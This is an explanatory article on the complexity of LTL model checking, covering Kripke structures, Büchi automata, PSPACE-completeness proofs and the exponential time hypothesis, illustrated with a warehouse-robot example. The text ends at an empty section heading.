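# Model size versus formula size in the complexity of LTL model checking

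## What LTL model checking takes in and how its size is measured

Model checking is a family of automatic methods for deciding whether a system with finitely many states meets a requirement. Engineers use it on hardware, communication protocols and concurrent software, where a fault may depend on a rare ordering of events that testing misses. A model checker takes a description of the system and a requirement, often written as a formula of temporal logic. It either confirms that every possible behaviour of the system meets the requirement or returns a counterexample, a behaviour that violates it. In linear temporal logic (LTL), the requirement concerns one behaviour at a time, and each behaviour is an infinite sequence of steps.

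In a well-known success for model checking, a researcher used a model checker to find a severe flaw in the Needham-Schroeder protocol, which two parties use to establish a shared secret over an insecure network. The flaw had gone unnoticed for about 17 years. Merz repeats the analysis in *Model Checking* on a deliberately small model with three agents, one of them an intruder who can store a single message. The model checker SPIN finds the attack in a fraction of a second.

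The standard algorithm for LTL model checking takes time proportional to the size of the system's state graph and exponential in the length of the formula. "Size" can mean more than one thing here, and how favorable this bound is depends on which meaning is used.

### Systems as graphs

Model checking usually represents a system as a Kripke structure, a finite graph named after the logician Saul Kripke. The nodes are the states the system can be in, and the arrows, called transitions, are the single steps it can take. Some of the states are initial. Each state lists the atomic propositions true there, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the printer is busy". For a program, a state has to include everything that affects what happens next: the contents of memory, registers and buffers, and the current position in the code.

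A run is an infinite path that starts in an initial state and follows the arrows. Where a state has several outgoing arrows, each choice leads to a different run. Every state needs at least one outgoing arrow so that runs can always continue. A program that halts can be modeled by adding an arrow from its last state back to itself, which makes that state repeat forever.

The running example is a warehouse with k robots and one narrow corridor. Each robot repeats a fixed loop of 10 local states, such as parked, driving to a shelf and lifting a box. In one of these states the robot is waiting at the mouth of the corridor, and in the next it is inside. The robots move one at a time, in any order, and a waiting robot can enter only if the corridor is empty. All robots start parked. A state of the whole warehouse is a list of k local states, one per robot. The requirement concerns robot 1. The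 proposition *request* is true when robot 1 is waiting at the corridor, and *grant* is true when it is inside.

### Formulas and what it means to satisfy them

LTL formulas start from atomic propositions and combine them with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), together with operators that refer to time. Whether a formula is true depends on the run and on the position in it. With the positions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the temporal operators have these meanings:

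- X φ ("next φ") holds at position i if φ holds at position i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds at i if φ holds at some position j ≥ i.
- G φ ("always φ") holds at i if φ holds at every position j ≥ i.

Only X and U are necessary, since F φ abbreviates true U φ and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

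The requirement for the warehouse is G(request → F grant), which means that whenever robot 1 is waiting, it is in the corridor at that moment or later. Gastin (2010) lists this formula as "response" in the course slides *Initiation à la vérification*. The slightly different formula G(request → (request U grant)) is a stronger requirement, because the request must also stay in force until the grant arrives. In the warehouse the two formulas agree, because a waiting robot can only move into the corridor.

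A requirement such as "two robots are never in the corridor at once", which has the form G ¬bad, is a safety property. If a run violates it, some finite initial stretch of the run already proves the violation. Response, G(request → F grant), is a liveness property. No finite stretch can refute it, because the grant might still come at the next step. This is why the theory works with infinite runs.

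A Kripke structure M satisfies a formula φ, written M ⊨ φ, if all its runs satisfy φ. A warehouse with a single robot satisfies the response formula because the robot can only go round its loop. With two robots the formula fails, because robot 1 can drive to the mouth of the corridor and wait there forever while robot 2 keeps circling, passing through the corridor on every lap. This run is a counterexample, and it can be described finitely as a lead-in followed by a loop of 10 steps. The two-robot warehouse does not satisfy the negated formula either, because in other runs the robots take turns. A system can therefore fail both φ and ¬φ, although a single run always satisfies exactly one of them.

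An engineer might object that no sensible scheduler would treat robot 1 so badly. The usual answer is a fairness assumption. Here it could be that if robot 1 is waiting beside an empty corridor infinitely often, then it enters infinitely often. The warehouse satisfies the response formula under this assumption, but the assumption has to go somewhere, and in Merz's presentation it goes into the formula:

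(GF(request ∧ free) → GF grant) → G(request → F grant)

Leaving out brackets, the original formula has 5 symbols and this one has 15.

### Automata that read infinite runs

An LTL formula defines a set of infinite sequences of labels. A machine called a Büchi automaton can define the same set, and almost every algorithm for LTL relies on this. The automaton has finitely many states, some initial and some accepting, and changes state as it reads the labels of a run one by one. It may be nondeterministic, which means that the same label can permit several moves from a state. It accepts a sequence if some choice of moves takes it through an accepting state infinitely often. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi pictures a green light that is on whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, so a run is accepting if the light comes on infinitely many times.

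Model checkers search for counterexamples, so they use an automaton for the negated formula. The negation of G(request → F grant) is F(request ∧ G ¬grant), which means "some request is never granted". An automaton with two states is enough for this formula, with state 0 initial and state 1 accepting.

| Current state | Label has request, no grant | Label has neither | Label has grant |
|---|---|---|---|
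| 0 | stay in 0 or move to 1 | stay in 0 | stay in 0 |
| 1 (accepting) | stay in 1 | stay in 1 | no move: this attempt fails |

In state 0 the automaton can read anything. At a request it may move to state 1, which amounts to a guess that this request will go unanswered. From then on it can continue only as long as no grant appears, so if the guess was right, it stays in state 1 forever and the green light stays on. A wrong guess ends that attempt, but another attempt may still succeed at a later request. On the run in which robot 2 circles forever, the automaton can move to state 1 when robot 1 arrives at the corridor and remain there.

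An automaton for the negated formula has to guess. Vardi proves that no deterministic Büchi automaton, one with at most one move from each state for each label, accepts exactly the sequences of 0s and 1s in which 0 occurs only finitely often. If robot 1's request were always on, "some request is never granted" would mean that grants occur only finitely often, so a deterministic automaton for it would yield one for Vardi's sequences, which is impossible. The unnegated formula needs no guess. Gastin draws a deterministic automaton for it, also with two states, which record whether a request is outstanding.

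Some formulas need only two states, but in general a formula of length n has a Büchi automaton with 2^O(n) states, that is, at most 2 to the power of some constant times n. This bound gives the running time its exponential factor.

### Three measures of size

Formula length, written |φ|, is the number of symbols in the formula. The response property has length 5, however many robots there are. The requirement that every robot eventually gets its turn is a conjunction of k such formulas, so its length grows with k. A user can avoid this growth by checking the k parts one at a time, because a system satisfies a conjunction exactly when it satisfies each part.

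The explicit size of a Kripke structure, |M|, is the number of states and transitions in its full graph. Its description size is the length of the program, circuit or list of components from which a computer can generate that graph. Hardly anyone writes a large Kripke structure by hand, so in practice a model checker receives the description.

We can compute the gap between these last two for the warehouse. The description lists 10 local states for each robot, with one outgoing step from each, and adds the corridor rule, so its size grows like 10k. The graph has a state for every permissible combination of local states. There would be 10^k combinations without the corridor rule, which removes some of them. With nobody in the corridor, each robot has 9 places to be, which gives 9^k states. With exactly one robot inside, there are k choices of robot and 9^(k−1) arrangements of the others. The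 total is (9 + k) · 9^(k−1) states, all of them reachable.

| Robots (k) | Local states in the description | Combinations (10^k) | States that obey the corridor rule | Formula length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 99 | 5 |
| 6 | 60 | 1,000,000 | 885,735 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 billion | about 7.4 billion | 5 |
| 20 | 200 | 10^20 | about 3.9 × 10^19 | 5 |

The transitions add comparatively little to the model's size. Only one robot moves at a time and each has a single next step, so no state has more than k outgoing transitions. If the robots could all move at once and each had several options, the number of transitions per state could also be exponential in k.

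The same growth occurs in systems other than robots. Gastin models an elevator for three floors with a cabin that has 3 positions, three doors with 2 positions each and three call buttons with 2 settings each. The description has 15 local states, and the product has at most 3 × 2³ × 2³ = 192. Gastin also describes a counter as a Boolean circuit, where 3 bits and 3 update equations generate 8 states, and a counter with n bits has 2^n. Merz notes that the graph is typically exponential in the length of the description, because the state space of a program is the product of the ranges of its variables. This growth is called state explosion. In *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen call systems "non-flat" when they are given as a list of components to be combined, and they treat the number of components as a separate parameter.

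The standard time bound for LTL model checking is |M| · 2^O(|φ|). When people call the algorithm "linear in the model", they mean linear in |M|, the explicit size. The bound is exponential in the size of the model's description. For example, adding an eleventh robot to a ten-robot warehouse adds 10 local states to the description, which grows by a tenth. It multiplies the number of states in the graph by about 9.5, and the bound on the running time by at least as much.

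### The complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with input length. Four of these classes are relevant to LTL model checking.

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of the input length in steps. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, although finding the certificate may be much harder. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NL, nondeterministic logarithmic space, contains the problems that a machine that may guess can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

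The typical problem in NL is whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. A nondeterministic machine guesses the path one node at a time and needs to store only the current node and the next one. In a graph with n nodes, naming a node takes about log n bits. For ten warehouse robots, at four bits per robot, 40 bits are enough to record one state in a graph with over 7 billion states.

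The known inclusions are NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE. NL ⊆ P holds because a machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations, which a graph search can explore in polynomial time. P ⊆ NP holds because a problem in P needs no certificate. NP ⊆ PSPACE holds because a machine with polynomial memory can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same space. NL and PSPACE are provably different, so at least one of the three inclusions is strict. Savitch's theorem, which Vardi uses repeatedly, converts any guessing algorithm that uses at least logarithmic memory into one that makes no guesses but uses the square of that memory.

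A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be reduced to it in polynomial time, and complete for the class if it also belongs to it. Unless P equals PSPACE, a PSPACE-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete when both the system and the formula may vary. Some fragments of LTL are easier. Gastin notes that deciding whether a system has some run that satisfies the formula is NP-complete if F is the formula's only temporal operator (with G available through negation).

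Vardi also holds one input fixed and lets the other grow. Program complexity, where the formula is fixed, is NL-complete, so the problem is no harder than finding paths in a graph. Specification complexity, where the model is fixed, is PSPACE-complete. By this measure, all the hardness comes from the formula. But program complexity takes the explicit graph as its input, so it leaves out the work of expanding a list of ten robots into 7 billion states.

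### How the results came about

In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic as a tool for reasoning about programs. A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke announced their analysis of its complexity at a conference in 1982, and the journal version, *The complexity of propositional linear temporal logics* (Sistla and Clarke, 1985), is the standard reference for PSPACE-completeness. Also in 1985, Orna Lichtenstein and Pnueli published an algorithm that is linear in the explicit graph and exponential only in the formula. Vardi dates the first explicit discussion of the link between temporal logic and automata to 1983, and the first proof that every LTL formula has an automaton accepting exactly the computations that satisfy it to 1984. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)* (Vardi and Wolper, 1986) used that result to introduce the automata-theoretic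 method of model checking.

People have drawn four different lessons from these bounds. The first is that the exponential growth in formula size is tolerable because specifications are usually short, an argument that Vardi credits to Lichtenstein and Pnueli. The second is that formulas do grow as they accumulate fairness conditions and assumptions about the environment, and the exponential then becomes a real problem. The third is that the model is the harder input to handle. Merz accepts that assertions are often rather short and concludes that the size of the transition system is the limiting factor in practice. The fourth is that worst-case bounds are a poor guide to running time. Merz gives some support for this view too, observing that search strategies with the same worst-case complexity can behave very differently on practical examples.

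## Why the general problem is PSPACE-complete

Sistla and Clarke proved that LTL model checking is in PSPACE and is PSPACE-hard. In the proof of membership, the model adds almost nothing to the memory required. The hardness proof uses a very simple model and puts all the difficulty in the formula.

A model M fails to satisfy φ exactly when some run of M satisfies ¬φ, so we can look for one bad run instead of checking every run. Demri and Gastin (2012), in *Specification and Verification using Temporal Logics*, call the question about all runs universal model checking and the question about a single run existential model checking. For PSPACE, it does not matter which we study, because a deterministic machine can answer one by solving the other and swapping "yes" and "no", which takes no extra memory.

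### Polynomial memory is enough

Let ψ be ¬φ. In the standard automaton for ψ, each state is a list of yes-or-no entries recording which subformulas of ψ hold from the current position of the run onward. Katoen (2007), in *Complexity and Correctness of LTL Model Checking*, stores this list as one bit per subformula. Consecutive lists must satisfy two conditions: if X α has a "yes" now, α must have a "yes" at the next position, and if α U β has a "yes" now, either β holds now, or α holds now and α U β has a "yes" at the next position. An algorithm can check these conditions while storing only two lists at a time. The only error this check would miss is a run where α U β has a "yes" at every position but β never holds.

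Each state of the product pairs a state of the model with a list. *Complexity of LTL Model Checking* (Katoen, 2019) gives a criterion for the existence of a run that satisfies ψ. The product must contain a path that starts in an initial state with a "yes" for ψ and later forms a loop by returning to a product state it has already visited. For every α U β with a "yes" somewhere in the loop, β must hold somewhere in the loop, so that it cannot be postponed forever. The path to the loop never needs more steps than the product has states. The loop may need about |ψ| times as many, because it may have to cross the product once for each "until".

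A guessing algorithm can find such a path without ever writing down the product. It guesses one product state after another, checks each step, and overwrites the old state with the new one. At some point it guesses that the loop begins and saves a copy of the current state for comparison. Its working memory then holds the following:

- the current product state, the next one and the saved one
- one bit per "until", to record whether the loop has fulfilled it
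- a step counter, so that the search stops

The explicit graph is in the read-only input, and a pointer to one of its states takes about log|M| bits. The total space is therefore proportional to |φ| + log|M|.

For the ten-robot warehouse and the formula F(request ∧ G ¬grant), a model state takes 40 bits. A list of subformulas takes 5 more, since a subformula and its negation can share a bit. The product may have about 240 billion states (7.4 billion × 32), but the search needs fewer than 200 bits to store three product states, two "until" bits and a 40-bit counter.

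The last step is to remove the guessing with Savitch's theorem. To decide whether the product has a path of at most 2^i steps from a to b, the algorithm tries every product state c as a midpoint and checks whether there are paths of at most 2^(i−1) steps from a to c and from c to b. It splits each of these checks in the same way until only single steps remain. At any moment it stores one midpoint per level, and it reuses the space for the next candidate. Both the number of levels and the size of a midpoint are proportional to |φ| + log|M|, so the memory is proportional to the square of that sum. The problem is therefore in PSPACE.

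This algorithm is too slow to use in practice. On the warehouse, it needs about 40 levels of some 50 bits each, or around 250 bytes, but in the worst case it takes more than 10^400 steps because it keeps recomputing the same answers. A practical model checker stores the states it has visited, which takes far more memory but far less time.

### A first hardness proof: Hamiltonian paths

A Hamiltonian path in a directed graph visits every vertex exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete, and Katoen reduces this problem to finding a counterexample in LTL model checking. This short reduction is too weak to prove PSPACE-hardness, but it shows how a small formula can make a small graph hard to analyse.

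The model copies the graph, with one state and one proposition for each vertex, and every vertex is a possible starting point. It also has a sink t, which every vertex can move to and which has a single arrow back to itself. The sink lets a finite path continue as an infinite run. The formula ψ is a conjunction with one part for each vertex v:

F v ∧ G(v → X G ¬v)

The first half means that the run visits v at some point, and the second that it never returns to v. A run satisfies all the parts exactly when it follows a Hamiltonian path and then moves to the sink.

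A graph with four vertices a, b, c and d and arrows a → b, b → c, c → b and c → d gives a model with 5 states and 9 transitions: the four original arrows, four arrows to the sink and the sink's own loop.

| Run | Every vertex occurs | No vertex repeats | Satisfies ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, t, t, … | yes | yes | yes |
| a, b, t, t, … | no, c and d are missing | yes | no |
| a, b, c, b, c, d, t, t, … | yes | no, b and c repeat | no |

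The run in the first row is a counterexample to ¬ψ, so a model checker given the model and ¬ψ returns a Hamiltonian path. Without the arrow c → d, no run contains all four vertices, so the model satisfies ¬ψ.

For a graph with n vertices, the model has n + 1 states. Each of the n parts of ψ has 10 symbols, n − 1 conjunction signs join the parts, and the negation adds one more, so ¬ψ has 11n symbols. A program can write out the model and the formula in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for LTL model checking would therefore decide in polynomial time whether a graph has a Hamiltonian path, and P would equal NP. Since the model checker answers "no" exactly when the graph has such a path, the reduction proves that LTL model checking is coNP-hard, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

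Finding a path from one vertex to another in the graph is easy. The difficulty comes from the formula, which uses 11 symbols per vertex to add a requirement that involves remembering which vertices the run has already visited. There are 2^n possible sets of visited vertices.

### The full proof: a computation as a run

To prove PSPACE-hardness, we start from an arbitrary problem in PSPACE, knowing only that some Turing machine solves it in polynomial memory. A Turing machine has a finite control and a tape of cells, each containing one symbol. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, possibly moves to a neighbouring cell and possibly changes its control state. On an input of length n, our machine uses at most S cells, where S is a polynomial in n. A configuration consists of the contents of the tape, the position of the head and the control state.

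The machine may run for exponentially many steps, so we cannot write the computation out, but we can describe what a correct record of it looks like. An LTL run is infinite, so it can hold all the configurations in sequence, and G can impose the same local check at every position. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (Rybakov and Shkatov, 2017) presents Sistla and Clarke's construction in this form. The version below is slightly simplified.

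For example, a machine might have two symbols, 0 and 1, and two control states, q and *yes*. In state q, it either reads a 1, replaces it with a 0 and moves right, or reads a 0, enters state *yes* and stays in the same configuration forever. Each cell contains either a plain symbol or a symbol paired with the state in which the machine is reading it, such as q:1, so there are 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 possible contents.

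The model is a ring. It begins with a marker state #, followed by a group of 6 states for the first cell, a group of 6 for the second and so on. Each state has an arrow to every state in the next group, and the last group leads back to the marker. One lap spells out one configuration. With three cells, the model has 19 states, and a lap takes 4 steps. On input 1, 1, 0 the correct record begins like this:

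| Lap | Marker | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | q:1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | # | 0 | q:1 | 0 |
| 3 | # | 0 | 0 | q:0 |
| 4 | # | 0 | 0 | *yes*:0 |

Only the formula enforces the rules of the computation. The model permits every combination of contents in a lap, including three heads or none, and any lap can follow any other.

They fit into the formula because a Turing machine works locally. The new content of a cell depends only on its old content and on the contents of its two neighbours. The same cell comes round again one lap later, which in the example means 4 steps later, so a chain of X operators can link the two occurrences. If a run reads #, then q:1, then 1, the middle one of these three has to become 0 in the next lap:

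G((# ∧ X q:1 ∧ XX 1) → XXXXX 0)

The middle position is 1 step ahead and its next occurrence another 4 steps further on, which makes five X operators. With S cells the chain has S + 2 of them. The formula needs one such rule for every possible window of three neighbouring contents. In the example there are at most 7 × 6 × 7 = 294 windows, however long the tape is. Write *start* for a formula that spells out the first lap and *rules* for the conjunction of all the window rules. The complete formula is

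(*start* ∧ *rules*) → F *yes*

This holds trivially for most runs, because they break a rule somewhere. *start* fixes the first lap and, because the machine is deterministic, each lap fixes the next, so exactly one run obeys every rule. That run is the true record of the computation. The model therefore satisfies the formula if and only if the machine accepts its input. Since we began with an arbitrary problem in PSPACE, LTL model checking is PSPACE-hard.

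With 1,000 cells, the model has 6,001 states and the formula has about 300,000 symbols, nearly all of them X. The number of possible configurations exceeds 10^304. The formula is long because every rule relates positions a whole lap apart, but its length is only proportional to S.

We can shrink the model further by keeping only one state for each of the 6 contents and one for the marker, with transitions from every state to every state. The formula then needs one extra rule to space the markers correctly, G(# → X…X #) with S + 1 copies of X. The model now has 7 states and 49 transitions for a tape of any length. If we do the same with a machine that decides a PSPACE-complete problem, we get a single fixed graph on which LTL model checking is PSPACE-hard. This proves the hardness half of Vardi's result on specification complexity.

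The problem remains PSPACE-complete even with a single proposition. Rybakov and Shkatov show this by replacing each possible content with a short chain of states and making the proposition true at a different place in each chain. This lengthens the laps by a factor that depends on the machine but not on its input. Demri and Schnoebelen (2002) had proved the same result differently in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, by turning a state with n propositions into a row of 2n + 2 states that gives the truth values one at a time.

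### Satisfiability and the universal model

The seven-state graph allows its labels to appear in any order, which connects model checking with satisfiability. A formula is satisfiable if at least one infinite sequence of labels satisfies it. Engineers have reason to test for this because no system can meet an unsatisfiable specification.

Demri and Schnoebelen reduce satisfiability to model checking with a universal model. For n propositions, this model has 2^n states, one for each assignment of true or false to them, and an arrow from every state to every state, so its runs produce all possible sequences of labels. If every state is initial, a formula φ is satisfiable exactly when some run of the model satisfies it, that is, when the model does not satisfy ¬φ. For the two propositions *request* and *grant*, the model has 4 states, and G(request → F grant) is satisfiable because some runs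 satisfy it. The formula is not valid, because on other runs a request stays unanswered.

The reduction is efficient only if the number of propositions is bounded by a constant. With 20 propositions, the universal model has about a million states and a trillion transitions. The hardness proof still works under this bound because satisfiability is PSPACE-complete even with a single proposition.

Sistla and Clarke gave a reduction in the opposite direction, from model checking to satisfiability. We can describe a graph in LTL by introducing a proposition for each state and stating that exactly one of them is true at any time, which labels hold in each state, and which states may come next. If χ is this description, M satisfies φ exactly when χ ∧ ¬φ is unsatisfiable. The reduction works well as a proof of hardness but would be a poor way to check a large system, because it moves the model into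 the formula, and the standard algorithm takes time exponential in the formula's length.

### Does the exponent have to be linear in the formula?

PSPACE-hardness makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely, but it does not rule out a running time such as 2^√|φ| · |M|. For a formula of 100 symbols, 2^√|φ| is about 1,000, compared with about 10^30 for 2^|φ|. Complexity theorists used a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP to exclude such algorithms.

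The assumption is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment to n variables satisfies every clause in a given list. Each clause requires at least one of three given literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. In *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh state the exponential time hypothesis as the assumption that, for some constant s > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(sn) times a polynomial in the input size. The hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for any function that grows more slowly than n, such as √n or n/log n.

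The hypothesis carries over to LTL in three steps:

1. A lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane reduces 3-SAT to the case where the number of clauses is proportional to n.
2. A standard reduction turns such a list of clauses into a graph whose number of vertices N is proportional to the number of clauses. A 2^o(N) algorithm for Hamiltonian path would therefore contradict the hypothesis.
3. The reduction to LTL turns that graph into a model of polynomial size and a formula with 11N symbols. An LTL algorithm that ran in time 2^o(|φ|) times a polynomial in |M| would find Hamiltonian paths in time 2^o(N).

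Under the hypothesis, the exponent of the standard algorithm is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. The argument requires every reduction to be linear. If the formula had N² symbols, the argument would exclude only exponents that grow more slowly than √|φ|. The bound also depends on how we measure the formula's length. Demri and Gastin treat a formula as a string of characters, and each of N different names takes about log N characters to write. The formula's length is then proportional to N log N, and the bound weakens slightly, to 2^o(|φ|/log|φ|).

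According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced on October 26, 2026, that their AI models had independently refuted the hypothesis. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI verified its result with the proof checker Lean. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that both the manuscript and the Lean version are public. The derivation above is still correct, but it no longer rules anything out because the hypothesis it starts from has been refuted.

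The third step does not need the hypothesis. An LTL algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than |φ| would still give a 2^o(N) algorithm for Hamiltonian path. *ETH and SETH lower bounds* (Pilipczuk, 2017) reports that the fastest algorithm then known for the closely related Hamiltonian cycle problem took time proportional to 1.657^N. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would not immediately improve on this, because the obvious way to express Hamiltonian path as a 3-SAT problem has to record an ordering of the vertices. That takes at least about N log N variables, and 2^o(N log N) can be larger than 2^N.

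The Turing machine reduction gives a stronger reason to expect an exponent linear in |φ|. Its formula has length proportional to the number of tape cells S and uses a fixed set of propositions, so measuring |φ| in characters makes no real difference. A 2^o(|φ|) algorithm would determine the outcome of any computation on S cells in time 2^o(S), even if the computation itself took 2^S steps. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would not by itself provide such a shortcut. It is still an assumption that no such shortcut exists. A proof that the exponential is unavoidable would also prove that P and PSPACE differ, because if they were equal, LTL model checking would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

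Katoen's 2007 lecture gives formulas of length polynomial in n for which every Büchi automaton has at least 2^n states. This lower bound needs no assumption, but it applies only to methods that build the automaton.

The refutation changes nothing so far for anyone using a model checker. Voss reports that Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables.

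### What a single bound for both inputs leaves out

PSPACE-completeness measures difficulty against the combined length of the model and the formula. A problem whose best algorithm took time 2^|M| · |φ| could also be PSPACE-complete, and that algorithm would be impractical for engineers with large systems and short requirements. The proofs are more informative. In the membership proof, the model adds only log|M| to the memory needed, and the hardness proof needs a model with only seven states. However, if a user supplies a compact description of the model instead of the explicit graph, the problem can be PSPACE-hard even for a fixed formula.

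Parameterized complexity can separate the effect of formula size from that of model size. Lück and Meier (2015), in *LTL Fragments are Hard for Standard Parameterisations*, call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input length n, where k is the parameter and f is any computable function. They contrast this with running times of the form n^f(k). For k = 10 and an input of a million symbols, 2^k · n is about a billion, while n^k is 10^60. LTL model checking is fixed-parameter tractable when |φ| is the parameter and the graph is given explicitly, because the algorithm of Lichtenstein and Pnueli runs within such a bound.

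A formula can be simple in some respects and still be hard to check. Demri and Schnoebelen observe that specifications rarely nest temporal operators more than two deep, or three with fairness conditions, and that people often cite this to explain why LTL model checking works in practice. But the Hamiltonian path formula is hard even though it nests them only three deep, in G(v → X G ¬v). Lück and Meier found LTL model checking intractable when parameterized by nesting depth, by the number of propositions, or by a measure of how closely the formula's structure resembles a tree, whichever temporal operators they allowed.

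## The view that the exponential is affordable because formulas are short

Formula length, unlike nesting depth or the number of propositions, isolates what makes LTL model checking hard. Lichtenstein and Pnueli argued from this in 1985 that a complexity analysis should separate the size of the structure from the size of the formula, and that the structure is usually the bottleneck. Bernholtz, Vardi and Wolper restate the argument in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking*. An engineer writes the formula by hand and has to understand it, so it stays short. A computer generates the structure, which may have millions of states. An algorithm that takes time exponential in the size of the formula and linear in the size of the structure can therefore be fast in practice, even though the problem is PSPACE-complete.

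Splitting a conjunction into its parts, as in the first section, also reduces the exponent. With six robots, the requirement that every robot gets its turn has 35 symbols, and 2^35 is about 34 billion. Checking the six parts one at a time multiplies the size of the model by only 6 × 2^5 = 192. The exponent then depends on the length of the longest requirement, however many requirements the specification contains. An engineer who revises the model can also reuse the automaton from the last check, because it depends only on the formula.

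### Turning the formula into an automaton

The algorithm converts the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, combines it with the model and searches the result for a cycle. We can work out how much computation each step takes for the response formula G(request → F grant).

Negating the formula adds one symbol. It would be a mistake to build the automaton for the original formula instead and then complement it, so that it accepts exactly the sequences it used to reject. Complementing a Büchi automaton with m states can require around 2^(m log m) states, so Vardi warns that this order leads to a doubly exponential blow-up. With m = 32, and ignoring constants, the complement would have 2^160 states.

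The negated formula is F(request ∧ ¬F grant), where ¬F grant means the same as G ¬grant. The next step is to list its subformulas: request, grant, F grant, request ∧ ¬F grant, and the whole formula. Each is true or false at a given position of a run, so there are 2^5 = 32 combinations of truth values.

Many of these combinations are contradictory. The entry for a conjunction has to agree with the entries for its parts. If β is true, α U β must be true as well, and if α U β is true while β is false, α must be true. The combinations that pass these tests are the consistent sets. In the example there are 11:

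- A grant now makes F grant true and the conjunction false. The entries for request and for the whole formula are free, which gives 4 sets.
- With no grant now but one to come, the same two entries are free, which gives 4 more.
- With no grant now or later, a request makes the whole formula true, which gives 1 set. Without a request the whole formula can be true or false, which gives 2.

Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen list the consistent sets for a U (¬a ∧ b), where 6 of the 16 combinations remain.

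The consistent sets become the states of the automaton. The automaton may start in any state where the whole negated formula is true (6 of the 11 in the example). In each state it can read only the label that matches that state's entries for the propositions. It can then move to any state that satisfies the two conditions on consecutive lists from the proof of membership in PSPACE.

Those conditions still allow a run to postpone an "until" forever, so the construction adds one acceptance set for each "until". The acceptance set for α U β contains the states where β is true or α U β is false, and an accepting run must visit every set infinitely often. An automaton with several acceptance sets is a generalized Büchi automaton. The example has two sets, because F grant and the whole formula can each be rewritten with an "until".

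*Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties*, by Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues, shows how to reduce k acceptance sets to one by making k copies of the graph, so a graph with 11 states and two acceptance sets grows to 22 states. In copy i, every arrow that leaves a state of the i-th acceptance set leads to the next copy instead, and the last copy leads back to the first. A run can keep moving through the copies only if it visits every acceptance set infinitely often, so only the states of the first acceptance set in the first copy need to be accepting.

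The automaton in the first section does the same job with 2 states, so the textbook construction produces unnecessary states. Demri and Gastin give a more extreme example, the formula consisting of p preceded by n copies of X. Its n + 1 subformulas do not constrain each other within a set, so there are 2^(n+1) consistent sets. An automaton that counts n steps and then checks p needs only n + 2 states. For n = 10, that is 12 states instead of 2,048. Demri and Gastin therefore simplify the formula before translating it and the automaton afterwards, and only then reduce the acceptance sets to one.

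Vardi reaches the same bound using alternating automata. Like an ordinary automaton, an alternating automaton can choose between several moves, but it can also split into several copies, all of which must accept the rest of the run. An LTL formula has an alternating automaton with about one state for each subformula and one for its negation, so its size is linear in the formula. The exponential appears only when we remove the alternation, because each state of the resulting ordinary automaton has to record which copies are active and which of them still have to pass an accepting state. If the alternating automaton has n states, there are up to 4^n such records. The exponential therefore comes from keeping track of many obligations at once, and the response formula has very few.

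### The product and its size

The product has a transition from the pair (s, q) to the pair (s′, q′) if the model has a transition from state s to state s′ and the automaton can move from state q to state q′ while reading the label of s. Every infinite run of the model is a legitimate behaviour, so the model adds no acceptance condition, and a pair is accepting whenever its automaton state is.

With six robots there are at most 10^6 model states, and the two-state automaton gives at most 2 × 10^6 product states. The corridor rule reduces the model to 885,735 states and the product limit to 1,771,470. The search reaches fewer still, because the automaton can be in state 1 only if robot 1 has made a request and is either still waiting or has just entered the corridor, where the attempt fails. There are 91,854 state-1 pairs in which robot 1 is waiting and 59,049 in which it has just entered.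 The reachable product therefore has about 1.04 million states, 17 percent more than the model alone.

The 22-state automaton enlarges the product by less than a factor of 11, because each of its states can pair only with model states that have the matching label. The table follows the textbook construction, where n is the length of the original formula.

| Quantity | General upper bound | Response formula, six robots |
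|---|---|---|
| Subformulas, not counting negations | n | 5 |
| Consistent sets | 2^n | 11 |
| Acceptance sets | n | 2 |
| States of the Büchi automaton | n · 2^n | 22 |
| States of the product | model states × n · 2^n | at most 6.7 million |

The running time also depends on the number of transitions. An automaton with n · 2^n states, where n = |φ|, has at most (n · 2^n)^2 pairs of states linked by a move, which is still 2^O(n). Each transition of the model appears in the product at most once for each of these pairs. The product therefore has size at most |M| · 2^O(|φ|), and searching it in linear time gives the standard bound.

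### Nested depth-first search

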